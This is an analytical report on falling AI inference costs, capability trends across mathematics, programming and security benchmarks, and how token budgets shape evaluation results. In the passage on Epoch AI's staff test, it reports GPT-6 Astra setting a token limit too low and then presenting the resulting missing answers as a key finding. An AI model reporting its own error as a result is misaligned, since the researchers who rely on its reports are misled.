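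Ord's figures describe what it costs to extend a model's horizon near its limit. An employer deciding whether to use the model needs to know what a typical task costs at that horizon, which the figures don't show.

The critic then tested Ord's claim about METR's trend by limiting spending. For tasks of a given length, the critic estimated the chance that a model succeeds and the chance that a success costs less than a set fraction of human pay, then multiplied the two to get the chance of an affordable success. If a model completes 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes are under the limit, the chance is 56%, so two hours is within its affordable horizon. If it completes 60% of three-hour tasks and 80% of those successes are under the limit, the chance is 48%, so three hours is just outside.

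From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was limited to 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human pay or not limited at all. A lower limit shortened each model's horizon, but horizons still grew at about the same rate. The strictest limits excluded some models, so those trends rest on fewer data points. Even so, high spending cannot easily explain growth at this rate under a limit of about 3% of human pay.

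Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. If the bill grows from $1 to $8 as the work grows from one hour to eight, the model remains just as competitive with a person. Ord's concern applies only if spending grows faster than the value of the work, and the critic found no sign of that in METR's data.

The critic's dollar amounts are rough. METR's data gives only a total token count for most attempts, so the critic multiplied it by the average of OpenRouter's prices for reading and writing. In the 40-step example, averaging $3 and $15 would put the cost of a $1.27 task at $21.42. The critic checked the method against a few tasks whose exact cost METR had recorded and found it reasonable, so the error is probably much smaller in METR's data. OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also twice Anthropic's own. Both problems would tend to make the models look too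 expensive.

### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

A bigger weakness is that the 3% figure covers only successful attempts. Customers also pay for failures, and among tasks of a given length, models may succeed mainly on the ones that are cheap for them. When the critic included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were often expensive, but changed little for most other models.

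If a customer can recognise a failure and try again, and attempts are independent, the average cost of each success is

(m + v) ÷ p

where m is the cost of running the model for one attempt, v is the cost of checking the result and p is the chance of success. Both costs are fractions of what a person would be paid for the task.

If an AI attempt costs 3% of a person's pay for the same task (m) and succeeds half the time (p), retrying until one succeeds costs an average of 6% of that pay when checking is free. If a person needs a tenth of the original working time to check each attempt, the average rises to 26%, of which 20 points are the checker's pay. If a person instead does the whole task after one failed attempt, the average is 63%: 3% for the model, 10% for checking and 50% for the tasks handed back. AI is still cheaper in each case, but tokens are a small part of the cost once a person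 checks the work. METR's tasks understate the cost of checking, because METR can score them without paying someone to inspect every result.

Failures could also cost much more than successes if the model keeps working until it exhausts its budget. If a success costs 3% of human pay and a failure costs 30%, a model that succeeds half the time costs 33% per success, not counting the cost of checking its work. Capping the spending on each attempt reduces this cost, and the critic's results suggest that a fairly low cap would lose few successes.

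### The falling price of a fixed result

In a February 2026 response to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain also pointed out that every model in Ord's chart was among the best available when it came out, so the chart could not show how quickly the cost of matching an older result falls.

His example was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much each. Judged by the price per token alone, the work would have seemed to be getting more expensive.

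A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall over a year. Denain very roughly estimated that, for AI in general, the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

Earlier estimates tracked the price of tokens, which made them less useful for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That figure does not account for any change in how many tokens a model uses to reach the same performance.

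Later work measured the cost of performance itself. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or a factor of 13 a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method finds the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates.

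One example is a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, which could score 75% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) puts the cost of the same score with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026 at $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Over those 18 months, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 80 a year, so this case is far from typical.

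These benchmarks differ greatly from most paid work. They consist of questions and games with clear results, and developers have had time to train small models to do well on them. Denain warned that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and can be more brittle elsewhere. He also suspected that models below some size cannot be good general agents, no matter how developers train them. The price of dependable work on long tasks may therefore fall by less than a factor of 13 a year.

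### Where the savings come from

The cost of running a model on a task depends on how many tokens the task needs, how much computing each token takes, how efficiently the chips work and the price of computing. Improvements in these multiply. If a developer halves the computing per token while tokens per task, serving efficiency and hardware each improve by a factor of 1.5, the cost of the task falls by a factor of 6.75.

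**Smaller models.** Better training, including distillation from a stronger model, lets a smaller model match a larger, older one with less computing per token.

A model may also learn to reach the same answer in fewer steps. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath example, the reduction in tokens more than offset a higher price per token.

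The software that runs a model can get more tokens from the same chips, for example through speculative decoding. Sparse attention reduces the work on long texts by relating each new token to only some of the earlier ones. Paged attention divides the stored results for each user's text into small blocks, so less memory goes unused and a chip can serve more people. Engineers can also compress those results or move them to cheaper memory.

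New chips do more computing per dollar, but this explains only part of the fall in the price of a given AI result. Roodman and Bye calculate that this price has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing did in the twentieth century. If they are comparing yearly exponential rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. At that rate, hardware would account for a factor of about 1.5 in the 13-fold yearly fall, and better models, better software and lower profit margins would account for the remaining factor of about 8.5.

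### How the best result can cost more every year

The best available result can get more expensive even as the price of any given result falls. Suppose that on any given date, each level of capability costs 20 times as much as the one below it. If the price of every level falls tenfold a year and developers reach one new level each year, the price of the best result doubles every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
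|---|---|---|---|
| Level A task | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Level B task | not yet possible | $20 | $2 |
| Level C task | not yet possible | not yet possible | $40 |
| Cost at the best level | $10 | $20 | $40 |

Two customers of the same company can see prices move in opposite directions. One who always buys the best pays twice as much each year as the year before, while one who stays at level A pays a hundredth of the original price by the third year.

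Whether the best model becomes less competitive with people depends on how much more people are paid for harder work. In this example, the AI's cost rises from $10 for a level A task to $40 for level C. If people earn $100 for level A, $300 for level B and $900 for level C, the AI's cost falls from 10% of human pay at level A to 4.4% at level C. If they earn $100, $150 and $225, it rises from 10% to 18%. Ord expected something like the second pattern, while the critic found a roughly constant ratio.

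Falling prices also limit how long an expensive new ability stays out of reach. If a model first does a task at R times human pay and the price then falls by a factor of f each year, it matches human pay after

log R ÷ log f years

By Ord's figures, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as an engineer at its full horizon, or 5.8 times as much per success if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. At Denain's rates, a fivefold to tenfold fall each year, the cost would reach human pay in about six to eight months from 2.9 times and about nine to 13 months from 5.8 times. The delay is therefore short even if Ord's estimate of the starting cost is right. A system that started at 100 times human pay would take two years at a tenfold yearly fall, and nearly three at fivefold.

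The critic accepted that the first human-level systems might cost more than people, but expected cheap ones to follow soon. Companies that spend more than 3% of human pay on AI may get better results than METR's trend predicts.

### Why price indices disagree

In 2026, estimates of how fast prices were falling in the same AI market differed widely depending on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and used benchmark scores to estimate the models' quality. Prices fell about 10% a year when each model's own price was tracked over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% when adjusted for quality. The estimates differ because buyers benefit mostly when better models arrive at similar prices, and much less when a provider cuts the price of an old one.

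But Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling over the period when it could be measured. Reasoning models had increased tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

This seems to contradict the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman found. The results probably differ partly because Zhu's index tracks the market as a whole, while Roodman's tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score. A company that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model can save far more than one that stays with a typical model or upgrades to a model that produces longer reasoning.

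The estimated price change also depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. The price estimate is more sensitive than the ranking because it depends on how far apart the models are as well as their order.

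### What OpenAI's researchers use in a day

The best evidence of heavy spending on real work comes from inside OpenAI. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day with coding agents, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These amounts use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so its own costs are presumably lower.

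An engineer at Ord's rate of $120 an hour earns $960 in an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents therefore cost nearly two thirds of an engineer's daily pay, and the heaviest users' agents cost more than seven times as much.

Usage had risen very quickly. Willison read the median from OpenAI's chart as about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guessed that the jump after late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Emberson found that use had recently been doubling about once a month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Six more months at that rate would take the median from $600 to $38,400 a day, so the trend probably cannot continue for long. In November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day.

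Spending per researcher can rise like this while the price of each task falls, because researchers give agents more and harder work. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. The agents' work had shifted towards technical help and monitoring experiments, though they were also writing more code.

These figures also give a rough minimum for what an agent costs to run. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300 per agent workday, or $38 an hour. This is about a third of the engineer's pay, but an hour of an agent's running time is not the same as an hour of human work. For the cost to match the critic's 3%, an agent would have to do more than ten hours of skilled work in each hour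 it runs. Some of OpenAI's spending goes on failures and on experiments it would never have paid people to do, so its cost per useful result could be well above 3% without making the agents a bad investment.

Researchers at OpenAI also have unusual reasons to use agents heavily. They do not pay for the agents themselves, their company owns the models, and faster research may be worth far more to the company than their salaries. Another business could find the same amount of agent work too expensive at list prices.

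The agents still need people's time. In the six months before the report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, according to Udinmwen, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If attempts were independent, agents would need an average of about two attempts per success on the research tasks and four on the coding tasks, and someone would have to check each attempt.

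## 2024 to 2026: which capabilities advanced fastest

AI models began to improve faster in 2024, most of all at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming and breaking into computer systems. Progress has been uneven overall. OpenAI's agents, for example, finish some kinds of research work alone and fail at others.

### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To find out whether progress had changed pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had the best score when they appeared. It then fitted a line with a single bend to those 17 scores:

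score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the time in years and T is the date of the bend. The score rises by b points a year before the bend and by b + c points a year after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept 8 April 2024, whose line fit the data best. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. At the slower rate, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would have taken 29 months, but the two models came out less than 14 months apart.

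With only 17 points, a bend could appear by chance, so Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times. A bent line fit better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI did not try a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than at a particular moment.

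The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives a smaller, later speed-up of 40% in October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% faster pace would double it every five months.

Reasoning models don't account for all of this acceleration. The best estimate for the date of the bend is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even the 90% range, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before that release. Part of the bend is probably the end of a flat year. The highest score rose only from 125.8 in March 2023, with GPT-4, to 127.3 in April 2024, with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model either, then scored 132.3 in May. Similarly, in METR's data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic has not described any reasoning training, had a time horizon of 30 minutes, against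 22 minutes for o1-preview, although the margins of error overlap.

Reasoning seems to have sustained the faster pace. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. GPT-4.5, which had a very large pretraining run, scored 137 in February 2025, five points below the version of o1 released two months earlier. The comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning somewhat, because developers had good reason to put their best work into reasoning models once these were ahead.

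The pace held through 2026. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with a score of 154. By October 2026 the record was 166, the score Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a gain of 12 points in 11 months, or about 13 a year, with no clear sign of a second acceleration. Small differences on the index mean little, because a model's score can vary by a point or two between Epoch AI's publications and because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026. By the middle of that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

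### Why checkable work gained most

An index of AI capability averages over very different skills. Steinhardt correctly forecast in 2023 that models' skills would be uneven, and strongest in programming, hacking and mathematics, where feedback is automatic.

Automatic checks provide the reward in reinforcement learning and identify the successful attempt when a model tries a problem many times, and these two benefits compound. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a checkable problem, and training on similar problems raises this to 40%. With ten independent attempts and a program that identifies the right answer, its chance of success is 99.4%. When work can't be checked automatically, a developer has no easy way to train for the same improvement, and a user who makes ten attempts still has to guess which is best.

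A less flattering explanation is that people have mostly measured checkable work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for particular benchmarks. Rising scores on such tests would then reflect what researchers chose to measure and what developers trained their models to do. Separating the two explanations requires forecasts made in advance, comparisons between tasks in the same field that differ in how easy they are to check, and work that people have graded by hand.

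### Mathematics

The 2023 forecast was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, but this happened in July 2025. The models failed only on the last of the six problems, which is usually the hardest, and in July 2026 several systems got a perfect score, according to an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra's blog.

The Olympiad doesn't fit this explanation neatly, though, because contestants write proofs that people mark, and a program can't score a proof by comparing it with an answer key. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training for this reason. Either the skill models gained on problems with short answers carried over to proofs, or developers had found ways to score proofs in training.

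FrontierMath is a cleaner case because a program can check every answer. The writer Benjamin Todd forecast its scores for a forecasting panel in August 2025. He recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which made him more bullish than most. The best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

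Todd gives two reasons for the miss. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also been thinking in percentage points. He now says that when a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so the odds (the number of problems solved for each one failed) are a better unit for the whole range. The first score in this table and the more exact figure for the end of 2025 both come from Epoch AI's review of a 2025 forecasting survey.

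| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 |

The odds grew about 34-fold in the first of these intervals, which lasted roughly a year. Nine more months at the same rate would have multiplied them by 14 and produced a score of about 91%, so the 2026 result was close to a continuation of the 2025 trend. But the right trend is much easier to choose afterwards. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3, and a forecaster who started from that figure would have predicted only 55% by the same method.

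Epoch AI also audited the test's problems and corrected errors in 42% of them, which raised scores across the board, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on the uncorrected version, where a correct answer lost marks whenever the recorded answer was wrong. The corrections probably account for some of the gap between 32% and 94%.

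FrontierMath problems all have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems like these and having new insights. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, OpenAI was reporting solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

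These results fit the explanation if "checkable" covers more than work with an answer key. An open problem has no answer key, but a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can confirm a solution. Counterexamples can be even easier to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966, two mathematicians used a computer to find a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check it in a minute, although finding it took almost two centuries. By mid-August 2026, Cotra had counted more than a dozen open questions for which AI agents had found a proof or counterexample that proof checkers had verified.

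In mathematics, AI could produce proofs that a program can verify before it could explain its research well, which takes a human reader to judge. In January 2026, she forecast a 20% chance that AI would, within the year, write from scratch a paper that a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. When she announced in August that this had happened, several people objected that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper.

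### Programming and security

In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, 421 people predicted, about a year ahead, how well models would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Most were young professionals who assumed progress would be fast, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
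|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters did far better than Todd's panel on FrontierMath, and they came close on most of the rest. Their one overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that programming suits reasoning models especially well, and others that developers work hard to improve this score. Both arguments look sound, and Epoch AI's reviewer found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%. The forecast was only a little early, since by 16 June 2026 a leaderboard reproduced by Digital Applied (2026)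 listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

The largest forecasting error was in security, where the forecast was 20 points too low. In the contests behind Cybench, a competitor breaks into a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, so scoring is automatic. That makes security a natural area for rapid gains. But the forecasters' stated reasons suggest they misjudged the companies as much as the models. Many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, which would look like evidence of a dangerous product. Others said the tasks sounded hard, and they did not extrapolate the trend. Developers kept publishing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on another security test, ExploitBench.

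Forecasts for longer programming tasks also became outdated quickly. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test and METR had few harder tasks to find its limit.

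Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data. Todd still considers theirs one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because nearly everyone else underestimated progress by a larger margin.

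The ease of checking does not explain every difference. Epoch AI also calculates its index separately for mathematics and software engineering. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A program can score both kinds of work, so the gap between the two models probably reflects what each company chose to train on. The time that checking takes may matter too. Checking the answer to a sum takes almost no time, while testing a change to a large program can take many minutes. DeepSeek blamed slow tests for R1's small gains in software engineering.

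### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI has tested models on work from its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Hong and colleagues graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning they would be happy to hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

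If a draft meets 13 of its 20 requirements, or 65%, someone must still find and repair the seven failures, which may take as long as doing the work. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% may overstate the models' progress, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

The test results fit this explanation. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, including programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and shown many of Epoch AI's own, it put so much into the chart that its point was lost. An Epoch AI designer with the same brief drew a simple one. Fable 5.1 does usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and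 now partly automates it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in November's round either. Epoch AI is a small organisation with particular tastes, and 11 tasks are a small sample, but a broader test supports the same conclusion.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

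Fable 5 fixed 95% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified but completed 16% of freelance projects. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because a freelance project is a much bigger job than a typical software repair. The freelance score is low, but it has risen more than sixfold since the first published result, partly because newer models also ran with better supporting software. FrontierMath scores also started low, at 2% in late 2024, and a model reached 94% less than two years later.

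In January, Cotra forecast an easier and a harder milestone in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of reaching each easier one in 2026 and about a 20% chance of reaching each harder one. By August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in making videos and organising events. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not find a documented case of one planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, although AI seemed able to do every part of the task.

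An event planner gets feedback slowly, from caterers and guests, and cannot try the same wedding 16 times. Video is harder to fit into this pattern, because nobody can write a program that recognises a good short film, yet Cotra thought AI might well be able to make one fit for a festival by the end of the year. She also admits to choosing milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Being roughly on track means only that progress has roughly matched her expectations, and she expected it to be uneven from the start.

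### Whether the training carries over

If training on mathematics and programming made models better at everything, the difficulty of scoring other work would matter much less. Developers seldom publish what they train on, so when a model improves at a task that is hard to score, outsiders usually can't tell whether the skill carried over from mathematics and programming or the developer found a way to teach it directly.

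Researchers who train their own models can tell whether gains carry over to kinds of problems the training didn't include. Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, adding programming in one run, but used no planning problems. Accuracy on the planning task BoxNet more than doubled, so something had carried over, though the model still failed nine times out of ten.

Games provide weaker evidence about commercial models because a game has a clear winner, so a developer could easily have used similar games in training. Cotra's easier milestone for playing games ruled out special training and allowed only a general-purpose set-up. She judged that AI had met it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, spread over several months, and a month later Fable finished the related *Pokémon FireRed* in around 50 hours. Within six months, the best models went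 from struggling to win at all in the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, according to Epoch AI's October newsletter.

Scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey also tend to rise together, a pattern the capabilities index depends on. For example, models that do well at FrontierMath usually do well at operating a desktop computer. Epoch AI's reviewer suggests this may reflect a common underlying ability, but it would also happen if companies trained models on all these subjects at once and improved each skill separately.

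The strongest evidence that these gains do not carry over generally comes from machine-learning research, because it includes both work that can be scored and work that cannot. On RE-Bench, a model has to improve a program and can measure its performance any number of times. By the end of 2025, the best model scored 1.13, above the level of human experts. Epoch AI's reviewer noted that these problems are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once. Planning a study provides no such score. In the staff test, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

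In its pilot experiment for that test, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

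## 2025 and 2026: projecting capability when it depends on the budget

In 2023, a forecaster could project a single level of capability for a future model. A model's score now depends on how many tokens it may use on each task, so a forecaster has to state a token budget with each projected score. How the score changes with the budget differs between kinds of work and between generations of models.

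### Scores at different budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team works mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Every model used the same simple agent software and had ten attempts at each task. When an attempt's record passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, while in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

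| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
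| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the token limit. By this measure, TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath scores. The total gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the lower limit was already 7.3 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

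These scores are also higher than a user with no way to check the answers would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The result also depends on how a model uses its budget. The team compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. If this continues, extra chips will do less to shorten the wait for an answer, because a model has to write a single long attempt one token at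 a time.

### What a fixed limit hides

Newer models usually gained more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues analyzed six benchmarks task by task, including a set of security tasks, and found that newer models solved more tasks on all six, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens on four. A test with a low budget can miss much of this improvement.

Suppose an older model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in budget, while a newer model scores 42% and gains 15.

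| Token limit | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35% | 27% |
| 1 million | 40% | 42% |
| 10 million | 45% | 57% |
| 100 million | 50% | 72% |

The newer model scores two points higher than the older one with a limit of 1 million tokens and 22 points higher with 100 million. With a limit of 100,000, it scores lower. To match the newer model's score at 10 million tokens, the older one would need about 2.5 billion, if its scores kept rising at the same rate. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four real models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the best model also depended on the limit.

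Security tests showed the change between generations most clearly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that larger token budgets rarely improved results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since then could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

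AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the difference as a time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the horizon on security tasks was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If the trend were 60% steeper than that, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months, so the budget affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of capability.

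Low token limits reduce the measured horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, and found that the tokens grow as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If so, they grow no faster than human time, which would support the critic who found a roughly constant cost ratio in METR's data. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow much faster than human time, so the exponent is weak evidence until AISI publishes the full analysis.

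### Converting inference into pretraining

To measure pretraining and inference compute on a single scale, a forecaster needs an exchange rate between them. In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord proposed a rule of thumb that counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pretraining. He based it on Jones's results with Hex and on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, which suggested that each tenfold increase in inference was often equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pretraining.

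Ord's example was a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand is four orders of magnitude, and 4 × 0.7 is 2.8, so the rule gives about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounded up. With such a large increase in inference, small changes in the exchange rate greatly change the result. A rate of 0.5 gives 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rate of 1 gives 10²⁸.

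Ruiloba Portilla's data can be used to test the rule. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He grouped models by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

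The difference is 1.16 orders of magnitude, since 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, rather than the 1.4 he gives. Each order of magnitude of inference was therefore worth about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training. His figure of 1.4 would make it 0.71, which matches Ord's rule almost exactly. The corrected value is somewhat more favourable to inference than Ord's rule, though still within the range he started from. The comparison counts tokens rather than FLOP, so if the models with less training were also smaller, each of their tokens took less computing, and inference was an even better substitute.

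This is one score on one benchmark, and the groups mix models from different developers and dates. Ruiloba Portilla partly avoids the second problem by comparing two open models that OpenAI released together. The larger one, trained with nine times as much compute, gained about five times as many points per extra token on SciCode, a programming benchmark. The smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench, so no single exchange rate between training and inference compute can describe both results.

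The rule fails altogether where performance levels off. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 625 times the usual budget, which by Ord's rule should match the effect of about 90 times as much pretraining, but the average gain was a third of a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores eventually levelled off in every half-year period he examined, although newer models could usually use more tokens before this happened. Ord had expected this, and doubted that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

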